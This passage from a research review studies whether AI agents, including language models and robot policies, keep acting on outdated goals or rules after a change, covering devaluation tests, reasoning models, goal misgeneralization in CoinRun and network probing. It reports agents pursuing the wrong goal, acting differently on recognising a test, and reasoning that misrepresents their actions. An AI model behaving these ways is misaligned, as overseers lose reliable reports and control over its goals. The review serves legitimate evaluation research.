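People in Hardwick's experiment stopped giving old responses when they had enough time to prepare. If language models were rigid for the same reason, reasoning before they answer should help. The clearest test is to run the same model with and without reasoning, as Ong did with GPT-4o. With neutral wording, reasoning raised the number of swapped answers from 14 to 20 out of 20 runs. When the prompt used the familiar words but didn't name the game, reasoning seemed to hurt, and the number fell from 14 to 7. Ong suggests that reasoning can reinforce a presumption by giving the model a chance to recognise the game and recall the usual strategy. With only 20 runs per condition, chance may account for part of the difference.

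Older results are also mixed. CogEval included a task in which a new door created a shortcut to the best reward. Adding a prompt to reason step by step raised GPT-4's average score from 0.56 to 1.00 but lowered davinci-003's from 0.49 to 0.09.

Models trained to reason at length can also return to familiar solutions. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered 84 competition mathematics problems and 80 versions of well-known puzzles so that the usual method gave the wrong answer. In the rabbit puzzle behind the Fibonacci sequence, a pair of rabbits keeps producing offspring. The altered version makes the rabbits permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary because the puzzle would otherwise be too trivial, and calculated the usual sequence. Another puzzle stated that it was not the Tower of Hanoi,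 and a model treated that statement as a typo.

A model might answer wrongly only because it missed the altered condition. Jang and colleagues therefore had another language model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of reasoning reflected the condition, and calculated accuracy on the attempts that passed. The table compares Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model, with QwQ-32B, a related model trained for long reasoning.

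| Problems | Model | Noticed the condition | Correct when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered AIME | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 75.6% | 59.1% ± 7.8 |
| Altered AIME | QwQ-32B | 81.8% | 49.2% ± 6.8 |
| Altered MATH500 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 70.4% | 56.0% ± 6.0 |
| Altered MATH500 | QwQ-32B | 71.4% | 47.6% ± 5.9 |

The reasoning model noticed the condition at least as often, but it solved fewer of the problems where it noticed it. It may have understood the question and then used a familiar method anyway. However, the margins of error overlap in both pairs, so the evidence for a difference is weak. The models also had different training, so the comparison can't show what would happen if one model reasoned for longer.

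Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then fell sharply. In the reasoning models' failed attempts, the share of such paragraphs grew as the reasoning went on, so reasoning for longer does not protect a model that is solving the original problem instead of the altered one. These results show that a model can notice a changed condition without acting on it, but they don't test a changed goal, since the task is still to find the right answer.

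Schmied and colleagues report a similar gap between reasoning and action in the button game. Their models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even then, 64% of the actions were greedy, meaning the model chose the button that had given the best rewards so far. An experimenter who read only the reasoning would have overestimated how well these models adapt.

A model may also receive a revised instruction while it is still reasoning. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) describes a test in which the experimenter cuts off the model's reasoning partway, inserts an update from the user and lets the model continue. One version adds a sentence, written as if by the model, confirming that the update came from the user. Comparing the two versions could show whether a model that sticks to its old plan is treating the new instruction as possibly fake. Jang and colleagues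 found a related problem, which they call input distrust, in which models treated an unusual condition as an error.

### Rules trained into the weights

In all these experiments, the model could read the relevant rule, payoffs or results in its context. Developers sometimes move a rule out of the context and into the weights, which saves the cost of processing a long prompt each time. In prompt distillation, the teacher is a model that has the prompt, and the student learns to give the same answers without it:

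L = Σₓ KL[ π_T(y | c, x) ‖ π_S(y | x) ]

Here c is the prompt, x is a user's request and y is the answer. None of the studies above tested such a student after the rule changed, so the predictions below are based only on the training objective.

Suppose a shop's prompt allows refunds within 30 days, and a developer distills this rule into a student model that sees only the customer's request. If the shop then shortens the period to 14 days, the teacher needs only a new prompt, but the student will still approve a refund 20 days after purchase. Only questions about purchases between 14 and 30 days old would reveal this, because the two rules agree on all others.

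Unlike the distilled student in the hall, this one can still read text, so the shop could add the 14-day rule to its prompt. It is hard to predict whether the student would follow the new rule. Its earlier training taught it to follow instructions, but distillation taught it to approve 20-day refunds and never gave it a different rule to follow. As a remedy, developers could include training examples in which the prompt states some other refund period and the correct answer depends on it, just as they could give a robot policy several instructions for one scene.

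A student model distilled from a reasoning model may be more flexible if it learns from the teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers. For instance, if each training example states the current refund rule and then applies it to the purchase date, the student can learn that procedure. Similarly, Algorithm Distillation copies how an agent learns instead of its final behavior. But a student that copies the reasoning could also learn its teacher's tendency to return to familiar solutions.

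A conventional content moderation classifier learns from posts that people have labelled under one policy, and then receives only the post it has to classify. If the policy changes, someone has to label new examples and retrain the classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy together with each post. An operator can edit the policy, and the model can in principle apply the new version to the next post without retraining.

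A classifier that receives the policy may still ignore part of it, as the robot policies did with their instructions. Overall accuracy would hardly reveal this, because if a revision changes the correct label for 2% of posts, a classifier that applied the old policy perfectly would still label 98% correctly. A better test gives the model the same posts under both policies and scores only those whose labels should change. The test should also give some rules neutral or invented names, because Ong's results suggest that a familiar term such as "harassment" could lead the model to apply its usual definition even when the policy defines it differently.

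A model that reads the policy for every post needs more computation than a small fixed classifier. An operator who needs a faster system can use the policy-reading model to relabel old posts under the new policy, then train the fixed classifier on those labels.

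## When does a failed test show a habit, and when something else?

A policy that repeats an old action after its goal has changed may be acting out of habit, but there are other possible explanations, and each needs its own control. The policy may have missed the change, or be unable to do anything better. It may have been pursuing a different goal all along, or it may treat the test as a separate situation to which the change doesn't apply. Watson and colleagues add that an animal may be confused, or may never have learned the task.

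### Did the agent notice the change?

A language model can state its task correctly and still act wrongly, so asking it what its task is may not be a sufficient control. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show this in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, which studies language models that act step by step, for example in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. They took single moments from recorded episodes and replaced the task with one for which the recorded next action was wrong. In one case, the new task was to put two phones in a safe. The agent was holding a phone beside a drawer and could have gone to the safe. It restated the new task correctly in its reasoning, then put the phone in the drawer.

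The agent had evidently received the new task. However, Liu and colleagues had trained it on examples that begin by restating the task, so it may have copied the task description without using it. A better control would be to ask the agent whether putting the phone in the drawer completes the new task. If it answers "no" but puts the phone there anyway, it has detected the change.

We can't question a policy that has no language, but we can offer it the outcomes directly, as in a consumption test. In the example of the hall with two doors, we would put A and B side by side, without the doors. If the agent takes B, it has registered A's lower value.

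An agent may also notice a change but not believe it. Jang and colleagues' models, for example, sometimes treated an unusual condition as an error. To control for this, researchers can deliver the same change in several ways, such as through a message from the user, a document and direct experience of the outcome. If the agent responds to the experience but not to the message, it probably doubted the message, since a habit would persist in both cases.

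Liu and colleagues also replaced the task with the meaningless string "xxxx" and told the models that they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6 Sol still took an action in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld and 94.6% in a simulated web shop. In ALFWorld, the rate was 99.7% when the situation suggested a next step, such as shelving a book the model had just carried to a shelf, and 28.9% when it didn't. Some models' responses mentioned that the task was missing but still included an action. Like the results for robot policies given blank instructions, these results don't show that the models would ignore a new task.

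The test with replaced tasks is more informative because Liu and colleagues repeated it during training. They fine-tuned seven models on recorded episodes for up to 800 updates. In most settings, the models repeated the unsuitable action more often as training went on. This experiment resembles overtraining in rats more closely than the robot results do, since it follows the same models from early to late training.

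Part of the rise may occur because fine-tuning makes the model better at giving usable answers. Liu and colleagues divided the number of repeated actions by the number of all responses. Before fine-tuning, a model may often give answers that the environment can't use, which can't match the recorded action. The model would then repeat the old action less often early on only because it was worse at acting. We could check this by measuring how often each version of the model takes the recorded action under the original task, where it is correct.

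### Can the agent do anything else?

Liu and colleagues confirmed that the new tasks were possible by running a correct continuation in the environment. In the example, the agent could go to the safe, open it and put the phone inside. This shows that a solution existed, but not that the model could find it. To test that, we would give the model the new task from the beginning, before it has started the old one. If it succeeds then but fails when switched to the new task partway through the old one, lack of ability can't explain the failure.

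*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that mistakes caused by difficulty can easily look like a lack of purpose. The language model GPT-OSS-20B had to navigate grids written out as text. It chose a best possible move 97.3% of the time in 7 × 7 grids but only 78.7% in 15 × 15 grids, although the goal was equally clear in both. An experimenter who moved the goal somewhere harder to reach might therefore mistake the extra errors for insensitivity to the new goal.

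The control is a changed task that is as difficult as the original. Arghal and colleagues swapped the start and the goal in each grid, which changes the agent's destination but not the obstacles or the length of the shortest path. The model did about equally well before and after the swap, whereas a policy strongly biased toward the old destination should do worse after it.

### The agent that ran past the coin

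An agent may also fail a test because the experimenter changed something the agent was never pursuing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging enemies competently.

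Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. They count an agent that dies or gets stuck as a failure of ability, and one that reaches the end without the coin as goal misgeneralization.

They also estimate how often an agent would hit the coin by accident, because accidental hits can make an agent look partly successful. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. The mazes in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reduce this problem. They contain cheese, which is the real goal, and a dish that ends the episode, so an agent that heads for the dish can't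 pick up the cheese afterwards.

To find out what the CoinRun agent was pursuing, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there and kept going right. Its critic, however, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to these estimates. Inferring the policy's goal from the critic's values would therefore have given the wrong answer.

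An agent whose goal was the end of the level would have stopped there or come back. This one seems to have had a preferred direction rather than a destination, which makes it hard to distinguish a wrong goal from a habit here. Testing from new starting points can help. An agent with a wrong destination should still find its way there from an unfamiliar place, whereas one that has memorised a series of moves should get lost.

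Langosco and colleagues turned this idea into a formula and tried it on example paths in a small grid. The formula compares how probable a path is for an agent heading towards some goal, whatever it is, with how probable it is for a policy without a goal. It gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location was goal-seeking, and 7% for a path that went wrong after the starting point had moved. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

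The CoinRun failure comes from training levels in which the coin was always at the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. So we can also tell a wrong goal from a habit by when the failure appears. An agent that learned the wrong goal from ambiguous data should fail as soon as it can play, while a habit should grow stronger with practice.

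Language models can bring extra goals from earlier training. Arghal and colleagues put a key in some of their grids but no door for it to open, and the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. Moves towards the key made up 75% of its mistaken moves. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. If we changed the main goal in such a grid, we couldn't tell from a detour to the key whether the model had registered the change.

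### A planner that fails the test

*Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* (Garrett, Allan and Daw, 2023) simulates a rat that always plans and has no cached values or habits. The rat sorts its experience into contexts and keeps a separate record of what leads to what in each one. It has to infer the current context from cues in the room, the presence of a lever, the way the trial begins and what happens next.

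In training, the simulated rat presses a lever, gets a pellet and eats it for a reward of 1. It then receives pellets without the lever, and eating them leads to illness, which has a reward of −3. After 30 training trials, it assigns most of these illnesses to the same context as the lever training, so they overwrite its record that pellets are good. When it returns to the lever, it predicts that pressing will lead to a pellet and then illness, so it presses much less than a control rat whose illness was unrelated to pellets.

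After 60 training trials, the simulated rat assigns most of the illnesses to a new context. The lever's return brings back the old context, in which pellets are still good. The rat plans correctly from this outdated record and presses about as often as the control rat. Across 20 simulations of each condition, the difference between the two rats was clear after the shorter training but not statistically significant after the longer.

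Longer training has this effect because it makes the illness more surprising. Suppose the rat estimates the chance of illness by counting past pellets, starting with one imaginary case of each outcome. After 30 good pellets the estimate is 1/32, and after 60 it is 1/62. The old context now explains the illness about half as well, which favours the idea that something else is going on. (The full model also weighs the cues and how common each context has been.)

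The simulated rat passes the consumption test, refusing pellets after either length of training, because the experimenter offers the food without a lever present, in a situation similar to the one in which the rat fell ill. An experimenter would see a rat that dislikes the food but still works for it, and only after long training. The usual criteria would classify this behavior as a habit, even though the rat plans every press.

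Garrett and colleagues got the same result in simulated rats after only 30 trials when the illness occurred in a different room from the training. They cite experiments by Bouton and colleagues in which real rats behaved this way. The simulations show that devaluation alone can't rule out that overtrained rats are planners with two contexts, but they don't establish that overtrained rats in general are.

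One control would be to repeat the consumption test with the lever in view. A rat that still refuses the food has connected the illness with the situation in which it presses. Another control is to change the value or the contingency in a different way. Garrett and colleagues say their theory has more trouble explaining rats that keep pressing when full, because fullness is itself a cue that is still present at the lever. The theory also has trouble explaining rats that keep pressing after contingency degradation. If a rat treated the change as a new context, it would not expect pressing to produce food there, and it should press less.

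Artificial agents could separate contexts in a similar way. In the LoCA test, for example, the agent experiences the new reward only inside a closed zone. A language model might apply a new rule only to the document that contained it. A model may also behave differently just because it recognises a test. Experimenters can reduce these risks by announcing the change in the same place and format as the original goal.

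### Passing without being sensitive

Some agents pass the test without being immediately sensitive to the changed goal or reward. The most common reason is that they relearn during the test. Withholding feedback prevents this, but freezing the weights doesn't if results from earlier trials stay in the agent's memory or context. The experimenter should therefore clear the agent's memory of the test between trials, while keeping what it learned about the change.

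Watson and colleagues note that an animal may start to explore when feedback is withheld and its responses stop producing anything. An agent that is exploring, or merely confused by the change, will perform the old action less often, just as one that understood the change would. Testing a copy of the agent that did not undergo revaluation shows how much of the drop comes from the test conditions. The experimenter should also record what the agent does instead, because an agent that has understood the change should switch to the action that is now best.

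The choice of score can also mislead. Studies of people often subtract the responses for the devalued outcome from those for the valued one. A person who makes 100 responses for the valued outcome and 80 for the devalued one scores 20. A person who makes 20 and 5 scores only 15, even though they cut back by 75% and the first person by only 20%. Watson and colleagues recommend adjusting the score for how much each person responds overall.

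The training text is a further problem with language models. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) discuss an experiment in which GPT-4 scored as more anxious on a questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and less anxious after a relaxation text. They asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4's scores therefore can't show whether it was in an anxiety-like state or was continuing what people have written about anxiety.

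A language model's training text also includes research on habits. The model could respond to devaluation after brief training and ignore it after long training because papers describe rats doing so. It would then seem to have acquired a habit from practice when it was only reproducing a pattern it had read about. The difference can matter even to an engineer who just wants the model to obey a new rule, because a model that relies on familiar descriptions may fail when nobody has written about that rule.

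### Excess habit or weak goal-directed control

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment that addresses several of these problems together. They start from a study by Gillan and colleagues in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes they knew to be worthless. Repetition may have made the patients' habits too strong, or their goal-directed control may have been weak. The patients knew less than healthy participants about which response earned which outcome, which fits the second explanation.

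In the proposed experiment, an agent earns rewards by responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for a long time. The experimenters then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing the change or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. They then test the agent without giving it feedback, and also check whether it knows which response earns which outcome. Finally, they silence the network pathway that links the cue directly to the response and repeat the test.

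The two explanations lead to different predictions for an agent that keeps responding:

| Explanation | Effect of training length | Knowledge of outcomes | After silencing the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess habit | Insensitive only after long training | Intact | Becomes sensitive |
| Weak goal-directed control | Similar after brief and long training | Impaired | Remains insensitive |

To check for the influence of training text, Schulz and Scheuber add a "told copy", which is the agent before training with a written account of the training history in its context. If the told copy behaves like the trained agent, reading about the history was enough to produce the result. If it doesn't, training probably did something the description couldn't. This second conclusion holds only if the copy can use such descriptions in some other task, since a small model may be unable to use them at all.

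Independent models should also try to predict the behavioural results beforehand, as they did for the anxiety scores. Schulz and Scheuber expect these models may predict the pattern for excess habit, which the literature describes well. Silencing is more informative because it changes the network and leaves the input alone, so the model has no new text to continue.

Nobody had run this experiment when Schulz and Scheuber published their proposal, and a brief search found no later attempt. They reviewed 43 studies, and none of those that used a model trained on text included a told copy or an independent forecast. The main practical obstacle is that silencing requires separate pathways for habits and goals, and current networks tend to mix such functions.

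Existing results cover parts of the table. Blocking one pathway in π0.5 made the robot arm reach for the right object more often, as we would expect if excess habit caused the failures, but nobody compared brief and long training. Liu and colleagues followed their models through training but didn't silence any part of them. The distilled student in the hall is an extreme case of the bottom row, because it has no knowledge of outcomes. Silencing its link from cue to response would leave it with no way to choose a door.

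### Looking for the goal inside the network

A failed test doesn't show whether the agent lacks a representation of the new goal or has one that doesn't affect its actions. Researchers can investigate this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from the network's internal activity.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network can plan even if nobody designed it to. The researchers studied an agent that has no explicit model of its game, Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square, probes of the network's activity could predict which way the agent would later push a box there, far better than probes that saw only the board. The researchers watched these plans form and saw the agent abandon routes that turned out to be blocked. When they edited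 the plans inside the network, the agent followed the edited versions.

We therefore can't assume that a policy is habitual just because it has no explicit model. But the Sokoban agent's goal was always to get the boxes onto the targets. It might plan well and still fail to adapt if the boxes had to go somewhere else.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's internal map of the grid. The probes marked the true goal square as the goal 83% to 99% of the time, depending on grid size, although they often marked its neighbours too. On average, 57.9% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise internal map rather than insensitivity to the goal.

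That conclusion needs a comparison with chance. An open grid often has two good moves out of four, so a wrong move may well be right on a slightly different map. The reconstructed map also predicted the model's moves less accurately than the real grid did (82.5% versus about 87%). Checking each mistake against a map from an unrelated grid would show how much of the 57.9% is coincidence.

A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. When Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity in a single layer with activity from a grid where the goal was elsewhere, the model's choices stayed the same. The choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once. The probe's timing also matters. The reconstructed map was about 75% accurate before the model reasoned about its move and 60% accurate afterwards, so a probe applied only at the end would underestimate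 how much information about the grid the model had encoded earlier.

Editing a network provides stronger evidence than reading it. If we write in a new goal and the agent pursues it, the agent can act on that goal, and it originally failed because of how it takes in the change. If the edit does nothing, we may have edited the wrong place. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified 11 channels that track the location of cheese in a maze. Editing them redirected the agent towards other squares, but moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have had other, unidentified ways to track it.

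The strength of an edit also affects the result. *RoboIRS* (2026) edits the internal activity of π0.5 while the network carries out changed LIBERO tasks. In some tasks, success rises with a moderate edit and falls with a stronger one. A researcher who tried only a strong edit could wrongly conclude that the network had no useful representation of the goal.

### A protocol for a new fast policy

An experimenter who wants to test a new fast policy could proceed as follows:

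1. Confirm that the policy has some input through which it can learn of the change.
2. Save one copy when the policy first becomes competent and another after much longer training.
3. Choose a change that makes a different action best, and check that the policy can perform that action when asked for it in some other way.
4. Reveal the change without letting the policy try the old action. Give an unrevalued copy the same experience, but with the value unchanged.
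5. Offer the outcomes directly, in the surroundings of the main test, to check that the policy has registered the change.
6. Run the main test with frozen weights and no feedback, and record every action. Give a planner the same information and the same test.
7. Restore the feedback and measure how long relearning takes.

For a language model, the experimenter would add a told copy and a forecast from independent models.

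Suppose someone applies this to a fast policy in the hall with two doors, where the old action is going left, towards A. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Agent | Goes left before | Goes left after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy, A falls to 1 | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Unrevalued copy, A stays at 4 | 90% | 88% | 2 |
| Planner, A falls to 1 | 90% | 10% | 80 |

The copy's fall of 2 points comes from the test conditions, so we subtract it from both of the others (assuming that the test conditions affect the planner equally):

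sensitivity = (10 − 2) / (80 − 2) ≈ 0.10

A score of 0 means the change in value had no effect beyond that of the test itself, and a score of 1 means the policy responded as much as the planner. This policy responded about a tenth as much as the planner.

Whether even that tenth is real depends on the number of trials. If each percentage for the policy and its copy comes from n independent trials, the standard error of the 8-point difference is

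√[ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.88 × 0.12) / n ]

With 200 trials, the standard error of the difference is 4.7 points and the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the policy might have no sensitivity. With 1,000 trials, the interval is about 4 to 12 points, or roughly 0.05 to 0.16 on the sensitivity scale if we treat the planner's result as exact. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size requires about 550 trials for each percentage.

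The trials also have to be independent. If a policy always responds the same way to the same input, 200 runs in an identical hall will all produce the same choice and amount to one trial. The experimenter should vary the hall's appearance and the starting position. A claim about a training method, rather than one trained network, also requires testing several separately trained networks.

An average of 0.10 can mean that the policy leans slightly away from the left door in every version of the hall, or that it switches completely in one version out of ten and ignores the change in the rest. The robot policies that succeeded at one request in ten followed the second pattern. The experimenter should therefore report the score for each version separately and look for how the successful versions differ from the rest.
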